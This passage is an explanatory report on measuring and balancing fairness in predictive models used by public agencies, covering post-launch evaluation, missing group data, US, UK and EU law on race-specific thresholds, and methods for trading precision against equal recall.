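The county's Department of Human Services presents the change more favourably. In *Improving Prioritization of Housing Services* (2023), a web page it has since updated, it says the model has made housing allocation more equitable. It cites a review by the auditing firm Eticas, which found few fairness concerns. Eticas examined the model before launch, whereas Cheng and colleagues followed the decisions staff made afterwards.

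A newer version came into use in 2025. Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Allegheny Housing Assessment* (2026) explains that half the score now comes from the predicted risk of homelessness. The old version predicted homelessness poorly, scoring 0.54 on an accuracy measure where 0.5 is no better than chance. The new version scores 0.68.

Among single adults, the Black share of top scores barely changed (52% to 53%), but women's share fell from 30% to 23%. The department attributes the fall to men's higher risk of homelessness within a year, 38% compared with 26% for women. It concludes that the update does not substantially change how resources are allocated, which is hard to reconcile with the fall in women's share. These shares do not show whether women in need are now less likely than men in need to get a top score. They also come from simulated scores, so they do not show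 whether the racial gap in enrolment has closed.

### What an agency can no longer observe after launch

Before a programme starts, an agency can test a model by comparing its predictions with past records of who went on to need help. Once the programme starts, its help changes those outcomes. If someone receives housing and does not become homeless again, the housing may have prevented it, or the person may have been fine without it.

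In the housing example, suppose there are 1,000 people in each group and the agency houses half of each.

| | Group X | Group Y |
|---|---|---|
| Housed people who would return without housing | 250 | 200 |
| Housed people who do return | 150 | 50 |
| People without housing who return | 250 | 200 |
| True precision | 50% | 40% |
| Precision in the records | 30% | 10% |
| True recall | 50% | 50% |
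| Recall in the records | 37.5% | 20% |

The agency reaches the same share of people in need in both groups, but it appears from its records to reach nearly twice as large a share in X as in Y. Most homes in Y also appear to go to people who don't need them. Both distortions are larger in Y because housing works better there. An official who moved homes to X because precision looks higher there would take them from the people who benefit most. A new model trained on these records could lead to the same mistake, because it would learn to predict low risk for people like those the agency had housed.

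The diversion programme avoids this problem, as Rodolfa and colleagues point out, because a new case triggers the plan, so the plan cannot affect whether that case occurs. The office can keep measuring precision and recall for everyone. This applies only to the next case, because once the office has used a plan, the person's later record reflects its effects.

Rodolfa and colleagues contrast this with a job training programme. If someone completes the training and finds work, nobody knows whether they would have found work without it, so the agency can't calculate recall from its records. The same difficulty affects any service that tries to prevent the outcome its model predicts. Agencies still need to check their metrics after launch because live results can differ from tests. In Amsterdam's welfare fraud pilot, for example, a disparity changed direction.

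### Ways to recover the missing outcomes

The most reliable remedy is to make part of the decision at random. When a programme has fewer places than eligible people, an agency can hold a lottery among people with similar scores and compare those who get a place with those who do not. This does not change the number of people served. Allegheny County already takes part in a randomised trial of services that help people move home, as one of eight sites (*Housing and Basic Needs*). In a punitive programme, the agency can check a random sample regardless of score, as the UK benefits department does.

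A lottery has to be fairly large to show whether a service works better for one group than for another. In the housing example, the effect is 20 points in X and 30 in Y. With 100 people housed and 100 not housed in each group, the 95% interval around that 10-point difference would extend about 17 points either side. With about 300 people in each of these four categories, the interval would just exclude zero. If the agency limits the lottery to people near the cut-off, it also learns little about people with much higher or lower scores.

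A second approach is to start the programme in different places at different times. If the agency chooses the order at random, it can compare places that have started with places still waiting. This suits a service that the agency intends to offer everywhere, but the comparison ends once every place has started. Allegheny County introduced its model for everyone at once, which is why Cheng and colleagues could not fully separate its effects from those of the pandemic. Staggering the start by office might not have fully solved the problem. If all the offices draw on the same homes, giving priority to one office's clients leaves fewer homes for the others, so the comparison exaggerates the benefit.

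Where an agency cannot randomise, it can estimate the missing outcomes statistically. When Allegheny County rebuilt its model, it used only the records of people who had not received housing, so the new score estimates a person's risk without housing. On its own, this would have left out many of the people at highest risk, because the old model had helped them get homes. The county therefore gave more weight to people who had been likely to get housing but did not. The usual weight is

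1 ÷ (1 − chance of getting housing).

Someone who had an 80% chance of housing but missed out counts as five people, representing themselves and four similar people who got homes. Someone who had a 20% chance and also missed out counts as 1.25 people.

This works only if the agency knows what separated the two groups. The county estimated each person's chance of housing from their scores, whether they had been homeless long-term, whether they belonged to a priority group, and who their caseworker was. But as Cheng and colleagues describe, people can drop off the waiting list if staff can't reach them for 45 days. People who are hard to reach may be at higher risk for reasons the weights do not capture. The method also fails if everyone with a top score gets housing, because there are no unhoused people with that score to represent them.

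The county checked the new model on live cases from March to May 2025, using outcomes within two weeks of assessment. Among people with a score of 10, 19% used a shelter or had contact with street outreach within those two weeks, compared with 15% under the old version and 8% of everyone assessed. A short period leaves less time for housing to affect the outcome, but it gives little evidence about risk over a year.

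An agency cannot identify who benefits most from a service just by estimating risk more accurately. In the housing example, people in X are at higher risk, but people in Y gain more. An agency that wants to allocate homes by benefit has to estimate outcomes both with and without housing.

### An audit of a public employment agency

*Applied and Filtered* (Galdón-Clavell, 2026) followed candidates through Barcelona Activa, the city's public employment agency, whose analysts search for candidates on a commercial platform and send shortlists to employers. The audit covered about 497,000 pairings of candidates with vacancies between 2017 and 2022, and divided the process into seven stages: receiving the vacancy, assigning an analyst, choosing search terms, searching the platform, receiving a filtered list of profiles, drawing up the shortlist, and handing it to the employer.

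The agency appeared to treat men and women equally in hiring overall, but not in shortlisting. Women made up 51.5% of registered candidates and 49.8% of those hired, a difference that was not statistically significant.

| Comparison | Women shortlisted | Men shortlisted | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jobs paying €15,000 to €24,000 | 7.4% | 9.5% | 0.79 |
| Full-time jobs | 9.0% | 11.9% | 0.76 |
| Part-time jobs | 12.1% | 11.7% | 1.03 |
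| Candidates aged 46 to 55 | 10.4% | 13.3% | 0.77 |

An agency could therefore have equal overall results even if women were less likely to be considered for full-time and better-paid work. The results are also incomplete, because Barcelona Activa does not systematically track what happens after it sends a shortlist.

The audit found almost nobody aged 55 or over in the data, although they make up 15.6% of Barcelona's workforce. The cause could be low registration, exclusion during searches or data preparation. A metric calculated only for people in the database would not reveal their absence. Galdón-Clavell noticed the gap by comparing the candidates with official labour statistics, which any agency can do before it calculates selection rates.

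The audit cannot establish what caused these differences. The data did not include candidates' skills or experience, 24% of records did not list gender, and the agency kept no record of analysts' search terms. The company that runs the platform did not disclose how it ranks candidates. The statistical tests may also overstate certainty, because the same person can appear in many pairings.

The gap between men's and women's shortlisting rates narrowed from about 6.5 percentage points in 2017 to 1.3 points in 2022. The overall rate also fell, from about 18% to 9%, which would tend to narrow a gap measured in points. If the overall rate was roughly midway between the rates for men and women, the ratio of the lower rate to the higher still rose from about 0.69 to 0.87. Galdón-Clavell could not tell whether the agency had become fairer or the mix of candidates and vacancies had changed. She recommends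 that agencies record decisions at each stage and monitor them continuously.

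## Check that the agency has the group data and may use it

An agency can calculate a fairness metric only if it knows which groups people belong to, and the law restricts what it may do with the result. The records it needs and the legal risks it faces depend on how it uses the group data.

| Use | What staff do | When they need to know someone's group |
|---|---|---|
| Measure a disparity | Compare a metric, such as recall, across groups | Afterwards, and a sample may be enough |
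| Choose between models | Test several models and pick one partly because its results are more equal | During testing |
| Set group-specific thresholds | Apply a different score cut-off to each group | Every time they draw up a list |

Only group-specific thresholds make a person's own group part of the decision about that person.

### Missing records

Rodolfa and colleagues found that the model's list of 150 people in Los Angeles under-represented those whose race or ethnicity the City Attorney's Office had not recorded. Each of these people belongs to some group, so leaving them out can distort a comparison between groups.

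In the worked example, an agency that gives 100 places to group A and 50 to group B reaches 30% of the people in need in each group (60 of 200 and 30 of 100). If it lacks ethnicity records for a random half of group A, it counts 30 of 100 and still gets 30%. But if staff record the ethnicity of everyone they select and only half the people they miss in group A, recall in that group appears to be 60 ÷ (60 + 70), or 46%. An official might then take places away from a group that has no advantage. Non-response bias causes a similar distortion when people who skip a question about ethnicity fare differently from those who answer it.

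An agency can find out how much missing group data could matter by assigning the people whose group is unknown to groups in the most extreme ways. Suppose 300 people are in need and staff know the group of 240. The programme reached 48 of the 160 in group A and 24 of the 80 in group B, so recall is 30% in both. It also reached 6 of the 60 people whose group is unknown.

| Assumption about the 60 unknown people | Recall in A | Recall in B |
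|---|---|---|
| The 6 reached are in A and the 54 missed are in B | 33% | 18% |
| The 6 reached are in B and the 54 missed are in A | 22% | 35% |

The groups may be equal, or either may be doing much better than the other. A minimum response rate, such as the 70% the UK benefits department uses, does not remove the problem, since staff here already know the group of 80% of the people in need. Contacting a random sample of the other 20% would narrow the range of possible differences between the groups. The agency should also publish a separate figure for people whose group is unknown, because they may be getting poor service whatever group they belong to.

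### Estimated groups

An agency with no group records can estimate them from surnames and neighbourhoods, as researchers did for the US tax audits. Random errors in these estimates make disparities look smaller. On the list with 75 places for each group, recall is 22.5% in A and 45% in B. If the estimate is right for 80% of people in each group, those it places in A include 160 of the 200 people in need from A and 20 of the 100 from B, and their combined recall is 25%. Recall for those it places in B is 37.5%, so the measured ratio between the groups is 1.5 instead of 2.

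Errors that are not random can bias the result in either direction. For example, estimates may be more accurate for people in segregated neighbourhoods, where police may also make more arrests. Staff should ask a sample of people for their ethnicity and compare the answers with the estimates. If they know the error rates, and the errors are unrelated to who gets selected, they can reverse the calculation above to recover the true recall. Estimates are much less suitable for setting thresholds, because a fifth of the people in this example would face the wrong group's cut-off.

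### Broad categories and small groups

The City Attorney's Office records race and ethnicity in a single field, so someone who is both Black and Hispanic counts towards only one group's recall. A broad category can also hide poor results for a smaller group within it. This could happen in Johnson County if white people were compared with everyone else.

The agency usually can't split a category in its old records, though matching them with another agency's data may help. For new records, it can let people choose more than one answer, store the detailed answers, and combine them only for analysis.

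Dividing people into finer groups soon leaves very few in each. Four racial groups, two sexes and three age bands make 24 combinations, so the 109 people on the Los Angeles list who returned would average fewer than five per combination. Pooling all 11 test periods would raise the average to about 50, enough to reveal a twofold difference in recall. Staff should choose in advance which combinations matter most, because testing all 24 at the usual 5% level would produce about one false alarm even if the programme treated everyone alike. For groups that are still too small, staff can read the individual case files.

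### The law in the United States

Race-specific thresholds carry the greatest legal risk. Courts apply "strict scrutiny" under the Constitution's Equal Protection Clause when a state or city treats people differently by race. The agency then has to show that it has a compelling interest and that its use of race is narrowly tailored to it.

In Students for Fair Admissions v. Harvard (2023), the Supreme Court ruled against race-conscious admissions at two universities. It reasoned that because places are limited, favouring some applicants for their race disadvantages others. The same is true of 150 service plans. The Court accepted that remedying specific, identified discrimination that broke the law can be a compelling interest, but held that remedying discrimination in society at large is not. This would make recall in proportion to the base rates especially hard to defend, because its purpose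 is to counteract existing disparities. The Court also criticised the universities' racial categories as imprecise, so coarse data can cause legal as well as statistical problems.

The U.S. Supreme Court took a similar line in Louisiana v. Callais (April 2026), striking down an electoral map that Louisiana had drawn to include a second majority-Black district. Justice Samuel Alito said the Constitution "almost never permits" governments to discriminate by race (Constitutional Law Reporter, 2026). Under a narrow exception, complying with the Voting Rights Act, "when properly construed", can still justify some use of race (FindLaw). Even so, an agency that sets thresholds by race would probably lose in court.

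Courts are less strict about sex and income than about race. They require an important objective for distinctions by sex, and usually only a rational basis for distinctions by income. San Jose could therefore set separate thresholds for housing inspections in richer and poorer neighbourhoods at much lower legal risk, provided that income was not a cover for race.

The law on choosing between models is less settled. In Ricci v. DeStefano (2009), New Haven had thrown out the results of a firefighters' promotion exam because white candidates outscored Black and Hispanic candidates and the city feared a discrimination lawsuit. The Supreme Court ruled that the city needed strong evidence that it would have been liable had it kept the results. Rodolfa and colleagues describe a dispute over what the ruling means for algorithms. Some legal scholars think it might prohibit any later adjustment that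 takes account of race. Others reply that New Haven's mistake was to undo a result people had already earned, and that an agency may still audit and improve a procedure for future decisions.

The second reading is more convincing for model choice, because the Court said employers may consider how to make a test fair before they give it. An agency should therefore choose its metric and model before it produces a list of real names. Choosing early does not remove the legal problem with race-specific thresholds, because they treat people differently by race whenever the agency adopts them. In 1991, Congress explicitly banned separate cut-offs by race or sex for employment tests.

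### The federal retreat from disparate impact

"Disparate impact" means that a neutral practice harms one group more than another, whether or not anyone intended it. For decades, federal regulations prohibited unjustified disparate impact by race in programmes that receive federal money. They went further than the law behind them, Title VI of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which the Supreme Court has interpreted as covering only intentional discrimination. Since 2001, only the government has been able to enforce the regulations.

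In April 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to abandon disparate-impact liability as far as possible. The Department of Justice (2025) did so on 10 December, without public consultation. It argued that the old rules pushed organisations into balancing results by race, which the Constitution forbids. It acknowledged that studying unequal effects can help uncover subtle intentional discrimination, but decided the costs outweighed this benefit. It also removed a provision that allowed, and sometimes required, recipients to use race to overcome past discrimination or low participation.

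The U.S. Department of Transportation (2026) followed in June. The Education Department made the change on 23 July (ABC News, *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule*, 2026). The Department of Health and Human Services, which funds many local health programmes, did so a day later (LeadingAge, *HHS Eliminates Disparate Impact Provisions from Title VI Regulations*). In January, the housing department proposed dropping its own rules (National Apartment Association, *Federal Regulatory Changes Seek to Limit Disparate Impact Liability*).

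Agencies may still measure disparities. The Department of Justice kept a rule that recipients should have racial and ethnic data on who benefits from their programmes, and it still accepts such data as evidence of intentional discrimination. Pillsbury's *US DOJ Rescinds Disparate Impact Rule* notes that guidance from July 2025 recommended checking the racial impact of neutral criteria. But an agency can no longer justify using race by saying that the department's regulations required it to avoid a disparity. State law may still require agencies to avoid disparities, as California's does for programmes that receive state money.

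### The law in the United Kingdom

British law prohibits unjustified indirect discrimination, in which a neutral practice puts one group at a disadvantage. The public sector equality duty, in section 149 of the Equality Act 2010, also requires public bodies in Great Britain to have "due regard" to the need to eliminate discrimination, advance equality of opportunity, and foster good relations between groups. An agency has to look for evidence of bias, though the duty does not prescribe a metric or an equal result. In 2020 the Court of Appeal found that South Wales Police had breached the duty because the force never tried to find out whether its facial recognition software was biased by race or sex.

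The Data Protection Act 2018 lets organisations use data on ethnicity, religion, health and sexual orientation to monitor equality, but not to make decisions about a particular person. An agency that wanted to set thresholds using such data would need another legal ground. It would also have to show that the thresholds were proportionate "positive action" to overcome a disadvantage or meet a particular need. The UK Supreme Court accepted that argument in 2020 for an Orthodox Jewish housing charity in Hackney that reserved its homes for its own community. The case offers only limited support to a public agency, which has to serve everyone.

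### The law in the European Union

EU law gives extra protection to "special categories" of personal data, which include ethnicity, religion and health but not sex, age or income. In July 2026 the EU's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (Regulation (EU) 2026/1744) amended the AI Act to widen the right to use these data to find and correct bias in AI systems. Previously, only developers of "high-risk" systems had this right under the Act. The new Article 4a extends it to organisations that use those systems, and to developers and users of other AI. As a reason for the change, the EU cites risk scores for public permits and licences, which can shut some groups out of public services.

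The use must be strictly necessary, and the agency has to meet six conditions:

- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be good enough.
- The agency limits reuse of the data and protects them with strong security, including pseudonyms.
- Only authorised people have access, and the agency documents it.
- No other party receives or sees the data.
- The agency deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period has ended, whichever comes first.
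- Its records explain why it needed the data.

These conditions suit measurement and model choice but fit group-specific thresholds poorly, because the agency would need people's ethnicity again for every new list. The ban on sharing may also make it harder to use an outside auditor. According to Mondaq, EU data protection authorities supported the proposal's aim but warned that it must not weaken personal data protection.

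Article 4a already applies, but the Act's main requirements for high-risk systems, including checks for bias, do not yet. They start on 2 December 2027 for many public uses, such as deciding who is eligible for benefits. For systems already in use by then, public authorities have until 2 August 2030 to comply, unless they significantly change the design sooner.

### The argument over group-specific thresholds

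Rodolfa and colleagues argue that some people lose a place when an agency uses separate thresholds, but that some also lose one when it chooses a less accurate, more equal model, and that this second loss is harder to see.

Suppose the most accurate model gives a white man a score of 0.62, enough for the last place. With a separate threshold for each group, the office gives that place to a Hispanic man with a score of 0.60, and it knows whom it passed over and why. If the office instead removes a predictor, such as the number of recent cases, to make recall more equal across groups, the white man's score falls to 0.55 and he still loses the place. But the new list doesn't show that a more accurate model would have selected him.

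A single model and cut-off that ignore race give the same decision to a white man and a Hispanic man with identical records, but separate thresholds may not. This difference will matter to anyone who believes the state should never take a person's race into account, even if both methods select the same 150 people.

Separate thresholds for each group keep the most accurate ranking within each group, and the agency can easily adjust or remove them. They can also help when equal scores don't mean equal need, as with the US health algorithm, although correcting the target is a better remedy in that case. But they depend on reliable group records. The agency has to decide which threshold applies to people whose group is unknown, and people may have a reason to change the group they report.

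### Searching for a less discriminatory model

Under disparate-impact law, an organisation with a good reason for a practice can still lose a case if another practice would have met its needs with a smaller disparity. This encouraged organisations to search for "less discriminatory alternatives". In lending, the federal consumer finance regulator removed that incentive in April 2026 by dropping disparate impact from its rules (Bloomberg Government, *US Fair Lending Enforcement Curbed Under Trump CFPB’s Final Rule*, 2026). Fair housing groups have sued to overturn the change, according to Democracy Forward.

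The search is worthwhile even without a legal duty, because models with similar accuracy can select different people. Many of the models that Rodolfa and colleagues tested in Los Angeles had a precision of 70% to 80%. Staff can set a minimum precision and compare recall across groups for every model that meets it. They can then check the best candidate on a later period, because with only about 109 correct selections, the most equal of many models may have come out that way by chance.

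Wilms and Heitz prove that the best trade-offs between a decision maker's aims and a single fairness score always come from group-specific thresholds. Staff can therefore use the distribution of risk in each group to estimate the limit on improvement, without building every alternative model. The limit may be out of reach in practice, because it assumes that the agency is allowed to treat groups differently.

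Wilms and Heitz also found that a model without access to the protected attribute can behave as if it had a separate threshold for each group. They used census data to predict which adults earn more than $50,000, and tested an existing training method that balances accuracy against equal selection rates. They then sorted people into 25 bands by their estimated chance of a high income and calculated the share of each group selected from each band. In the most accurate version of the model, both groups had roughly the same cut-off. In a version whose selection rates differed by only five percentage points, the cut-off was lower for one group and higher for the other, although less sharp than an explicit threshold. This is possible because other information about people can reveal their group.

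Wilms and Heitz call this a single anecdotal result, but their theorem gives a reason to expect it elsewhere. The result also weakens the legal distinction between choosing a more equal model and setting explicit thresholds. They ask whether, if explicit thresholds are discriminatory, a model that reproduces them is discriminatory too. Courts may still treat the two differently, because an agency using such a model does not classify anyone by group. An agency that chooses a model for its more equal results can run the same test in bands to see how differently the model treats people at similar risk.

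## Turn the metric into a list and compare the cost of the options

Once an agency has chosen a metric and knows how it may use group data, it can work out how many places each group should get. Because the programme's capacity is fixed, the new list may miss people in need whom the old one would have reached. Staff should estimate how many before anyone argues about whether greater equality justifies missing them.

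### Balancing recall step by step

Rodolfa and colleagues used this procedure to equalise recall in Los Angeles:

1. Take a past period whose outcomes the office already knows, and count the people in need in each group.
2. Sort each group by score, highest first, and break ties at random.
3. Go down each group's list and calculate the running recall at every person, meaning the share of the group's people in need found so far.
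4. Merge the lists in order of running recall. If two people have the same running recall, the one nearer the top of their own group's list goes first.
5. Count off the first k people and note how many come from each group.
6. Score the people who are eligible now, and take that number from the top of each group.

Suppose a programme has four places for ten people, six in group A and four in group B.

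| Person | Score | In need? | Running recall in the group | Place in the merged list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0.90 | Yes | 25% | 1 |
| A2 | 0.85 | Yes | 50% | 3 or 4 |
| A3 | 0.80 | Yes | 75% | 5 |
| A4 | 0.70 | No | 75% | 6 |
| A5 | 0.60 | Yes | 100% | 9 |
| A6 | 0.50 | No | 100% | 10 |
| B1 | 0.75 | Yes | 50% | 2 |
| B2 | 0.65 | No | 50% | 3 or 4 |
| B3 | 0.55 | Yes | 100% | 7 |
| B4 | 0.40 | No | 100% | 8 |

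The four highest scores belong to A1, A2, A3 and B1. All four people are in need, so precision is 100%. Recall is 75% in group A (three of four) and 50% in group B (one of two). The merged list instead contains A1, A2, B1 and B2. Its recall is 50% in both groups, and its precision is 75%.

A3, who was in need, loses a place to B2, who turns out not to need the help. Nobody in need in group B benefits, because the group's recall was already 50%.

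A list this short exaggerates the effect of swapping one person. Each person is a quarter of the list, and recall in group B can only be 0%, 50% or 100%. If the scores are accurate probabilities, A3 was only 15 percentage points more likely than B2 to be in need, so over many such lists the swap would lower precision by about 4 points on average, from 82.5% to about 79%, instead of by 25. On a list of 150, replacing one correct name with a wrong one lowers precision by 0.7 points.

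The last step carries forward the number of places for each group, not a score cut-off. Scores tend to drift over time, so last year's cut-offs might select too many or too few people (Lamba, Rodolfa and Ghani, 2021, *An Empirical Comparison of Bias Reduction Methods on Real-World Problems*).

The procedure works for any metric that moves in only one direction as a list gets longer, such as recall, the selection rate or the false positive rate, which can only rise. Precision can rise or fall. In group A it starts at 100%, drops to 75% at the fourth person, rises to 80% at the fifth and ends at 67%. Several divisions of the places might therefore equalise precision, or none might.

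A small change makes recall proportional to the base rates. Staff choose a reference group and set a target for each other group by multiplying the reference group's recall by the ratio of the other group's base rate to its own. They raise all the targets together until the list is full. In the example, the base rates are 67% in A and 50% in B, so recall in A should be 1.33 times recall in B. No division of the four places achieves this. Three and one gives a ratio of 1.5, and two and two gives 1.

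### The options in Los Angeles

Rodolfa and colleagues found that selecting the 150 people with the highest scores gave similar recall for Black and white people but much lower recall for Hispanic people. The recall targets they later calculated imply that Hispanic people returned at about 1.2 times the rate of white people. If plans work, using the unadjusted list would therefore have widened the gap between these two groups. Equal recall avoids widening the gap, while proportional recall aims to narrow it.

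The researchers gave the City Attorney's Office each version in two sizes. The larger list included the original 150 people plus others from the under-represented groups, while the smaller kept the programme at 150.

| Option | Plans | Recall | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest scores | 150 | Low for Hispanic people | Precision of 72.7% |
| Equal recall, larger programme | 218 | About 0.81% in every group | Nobody loses a place |
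| Proportional recall, larger programme | 228 | White 0.66%, Hispanic 0.80%, Black 1.04% | Nobody loses a place |
| Equal recall, same size | 150 | Equal | Precision of 70.7%, many more Hispanic people, fewer Black people |
| Proportional recall, same size | 150 | In proportion to base rates | Precision of 70.7%, many more Hispanic people, a similar number of Black people |

In the larger programme, equalising recall would take more staff time. The office would have to prepare 68 more plans to bring every other group up to 0.81%, the highest recall of any group on the original list. At that level, the programme would reach about 149 of the 18,374 people who returned, 40 more than the original list did. Roughly 59% of the additional plans would therefore be used, compared with 73% of the original 150. The additional people are still 13 times as likely to return as the average eligible person.

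If the programme stays at 150 places, the people harmed are those who lose theirs. At a precision of 70.7%, 106 of the 150 people selected return, instead of 109. The office would prepare three more plans that nobody uses, and three more people would return without one. Chance and changing circumstances had a larger effect than this, as correct selections fell from 109 in the first half of 2017 to 104 in the second without any adjustment.

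The three people are a net figure, and more than three places go to different people. With 106 correct selections and equal recall, recall for white people falls from 0.66% to about 0.58%, the same as for every other group. Some white people lose places to Hispanic people with slightly lower scores. Black people also lose places, even though they return more often than white people. An office that wants to reduce disparities in criminal justice might find this hard to accept, and it is the main practical argument for the proportional version. However, that version is harder to defend in an American court.

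These figures probably make balancing look a little easier than it is. The procedure requires data on who returned, and the researchers appear to have measured precision on the same half-year they used to divide the places. In practice the office has to divide the places using data from one period and apply that division to the next, when the groups' scores and rates of return may have changed.

### A test on later periods in four programmes

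Rodolfa and colleagues tested this in Johnson County, San Jose, El Salvador and the American school fundraising programme. They trained models on one set of records, used a later set to choose a model and divide the places, then retrained the model and applied the division to a third, still later set. They repeated this with all three sets moved forward in time.

| Programme | Length of list | Later periods tested | One percentage point of precision |
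|---|---|---|---|
| Johnson County | 500 people | 10 | 5 people |
| San Jose | 500 properties | 9 | 5 properties |
| El Salvador | 10,000 pupils | 5 | 100 pupils |
| School fundraising | 1,000 projects | 10 | 10 projects |

Before adjustment, disparities in recall across the four programmes ranged from 50% in Johnson County, in favour of white people, to as much as 250% in El Salvador. Dividing the places by group brought recall much closer to parity and changed precision by no more than one percentage point in any programme.

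The researchers also report that none of the changes in precision was statistically significant. This is weak evidence that precision did not fall, because a test on only five to ten periods could easily miss a small loss. The size of the change is more informative. In Johnson County, the model raised precision to more than four times the base rate, so a loss of one point would give up very little of the gain. In El Salvador, a loss of one point could still mean that 100 pupils who were about to leave school went without support.

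The most detailed results come from Johnson County. In one test period, every model the researchers had trained favoured white people, so choosing a different one would not have produced parity. Dividing the places by group changed precision by an average of only 0.06 percentage points across all the models. Dividing them among three groups consistently brought recall for Black and white people close together, but results for Hispanic people, a much smaller group, were less stable.

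The researchers got worse results when they chose the best model for each group separately, a more elaborate method that ought to suit groups whose circumstances differ. For a small group, the model with the best past results often owes those results to chance. The procedure then overestimates the model's precision and reserves too few places for the group, so recall falls short in the next period. The problem largely disappeared when the researchers resampled the data so that Hispanic people made up more than 20% of the population.

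The same team designed the method, built the models and ran the tests, so independent evidence matters. One such source is *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness* (2023), which compared more than 11,000 models on 11 prediction tasks. In every case, adjusting the most accurate model after training could match the best available compromise between accuracy and equal error rates. The paper measured the models' accuracy, not their precision on a short list, so it is stronger evidence for the method than for the claim that the loss of precision is negligible.

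### What the alternatives cost

An agency may be unable to use separate thresholds, most obviously where the law forbids them for racial groups. Lamba and colleagues therefore tried several alternatives on the same four programmes.

| Method | Result |
|---|---|
| Remove the group from the model's inputs | Somewhat fairer in two programmes, no change in San Jose, slightly less fair in Johnson County |
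| Rebalance the groups or outcomes in the training data | Inconsistent across programmes |
| Penalise unequal recall during training | Inconsistent across programmes |
| Choose a fairer model from those already trained | Fairer only at a considerable cost in precision |
| Separate thresholds for each group | Removed disparities consistently, with no appreciable loss of precision |

As in the tax audit study, penalties during training can equalise recall at the model's own cut-off without equalising it on a short list. Rodolfa and colleagues trained a model this way for Johnson County, but when they took the top 500 people, recall was no more equal than with an ordinary model.

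The results for model choice matter most to an agency that cannot set thresholds by group. It can still look for a more equal model among those it has trained, but it may not find one, and it should expect to lose more precision than Los Angeles did. Lamba and colleagues also tried setting a maximum disparity, rather than a minimum precision, and choosing the most precise model within that limit, though sometimes no model may meet it.

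Adjusting a single cut-off offers even less. Singh, Kalita and Singh (2026), in *Operationalizing Fairness*, propose choosing one cut-off for everyone that minimises

a × false negative rate + b × false positive rate + c × gap in recall,

where the agency sets the weights a, b and c. If that cut-off would select more people than the programme can serve, the agency raises it until the list fits. On standard research datasets, capacity determined the final cut-off in more than 80% of the combinations the researchers tried.

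When capacity sets a single cut-off, the list is the k people with the highest scores, and giving more weight to equality cannot change who is on it. When the formula sets the cut-off instead, some places may stay empty, which makes little sense when people are waiting for the service. An agency that wants one cut-off and a full list can make recall more equal only by changing the model, its data or its target.

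### Drawing the frontier

An agency can compromise between the highest scores and exact parity. A Pareto frontier shows the best compromises, where the agency cannot do better on one aim without doing worse on the other.

We can draw one for groups A and B, which have 1,000 people each and share 150 places. As before, 200 people in A and 100 in B are in need. In the earlier example, precision stayed at 60% however many people the agency took from a group, so moving places between groups didn't change how many people in need got one. This time, we assume that the chance of being in need falls as the agency goes down each list. In A it starts at about 90% and falls by 0.4 percentage points with each person. In B it starts at about 80% and falls by 0.8 points.

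| Places for A and B | People in need reached, on average | Recall in A and B | Gap in recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 121 and 29 (proportional recall) | 99.5 | 39.8% and 19.8% | 20.0 points |
| 108 and 42 (highest scores) | 100.4 | 36.9% and 26.5% | 10.4 points |
| 100 and 50 | 100.0 | 35.0% and 30.0% | 5.0 points |
| 92 and 58 (equal recall) | 98.8 | 32.9% and 32.9% | None |
| 75 and 75 (equal selection rates) | 93.8 | 28.1% and 37.5% | 9.4 points |

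Staff plot each division as a point on a chart, with the number of people in need who are reached on the horizontal axis and the gap in recall on the vertical axis. They then cross out any division if another does better on one aim and at least as well on the other. With 150 places, there are 151 divisions to check for two groups and 11,476 for three, which a computer can still check in moments.

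If the aim is equal recall, the frontier runs from a split of 108 and 42 places to one of 92 and 58. A split of 75 each is off the frontier, because 100 and 50 reaches more people with a smaller gap. A less accurate model that reached 95 people with a gap of five points would also be off it. Proportional recall is off this frontier only because the chart measures distance from equal recall. If the chart measured distance from proportional recall, the frontier would run from 108 and 42 to 121 and 29, so the agency has to choose the metric before it draws the chart.

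Equalising the two groups can mean that only slightly fewer people in need get a place. Moving the first eight places from A to B halves the gap, and an average of 0.4 fewer people in need get a place. Moving another eight closes the gap and lowers the average by a further 1.2. Each move lowers it by the chance that the person losing the place is in need, minus the chance that the person gaining it is. At the single cut-off, both chances are about 47%, so the first move makes almost no difference. By the last move, someone with a 53% chance is losing a place to someone with a 34% chance. Because this difference widens with each move, moving twice as many places makes the total loss about four times as large.

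If an agency finds that exact parity means giving up too much, it should therefore consider divisions just short of parity, which can often keep most of the equality while giving up far less.

Wilms and Heitz describe a more general method that also covers programmes without a fixed number of places. Staff try every combination of cut-offs on a fine grid, score each combination on both aims and keep the ones that no other beats. In a simulation with two groups, Wilms and Heitz tested about four million combinations.

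The result depends on how accurately the agency estimates the distribution of risk in each group. If a model exaggerates risk in one group, the agency will expect to find more people in need there than it does, and the chart will understate how many fewer people in need the programme would reach by moving places to that group. It is sensible to draw the frontier using data from one period and check the chosen division on data from the next, as in the four-programme study.

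### When equal recall is expensive

Rodolfa and colleagues suggest two reasons why equality reduced precision so little in their programmes. The programmes had few places, so their cut-offs were high, with many people in need just above and just below them. The models also worked reasonably well for every group. The researchers expected equality to reduce precision more in a programme with more places, but when they varied the length of the Johnson County list, equality hardly changed precision at any length they tried. How well the model works for each group may therefore matter more than the number of places.

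Bachmat and Livni Navon consider a case where that condition fails, in which two groups have the same base rate but the model can identify more high-risk people in one than in the other. Equal recall then gives at least as many places to the group where the model identifies fewer, because the agency needs more places there to find the same number of high-risk people. They prove that there is no limit to the loss this can cause.

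Suppose each group has 1,000 people, of whom 100 are in need, and the agency has 100 places. In group A, the model picks out 100 people with an 80% chance of being in need. In group B, the records are so poor that everyone gets a score of 10%.

| Rule | Places for A and B | People in need reached | Recall in A and B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest scores | 100 and 0 | 80 | 80% and 0% |
| Equal recall | 11 and 89 | 18 | About 9% in both |
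| Bachmat and Livni Navon's alternatives | 50 and 50 | 45 | 40% and 5% |

Under equal recall, the agency fills nearly nine-tenths of the places effectively at random, and the programme reaches fewer than a quarter as many people in need as before. Few officials would accept either that result or a programme that never reaches group B.

Bachmat and Livni Navon propose two rules that limit the loss. When the two groups are the same size, "proportional fairness" (unrelated to recall in proportion to the base rates) maximises the product of the numbers reached in each. Under "achievable equal opportunity", the agency works out how many people in need it could reach in each group if that group got every place, then reaches the same share of that number in both groups. In the example, those numbers are 80 in A and 10 in B, so the agency reaches half of each. With two groups of equal size, both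 rules guarantee at least half as many correct selections as the list of highest scores.

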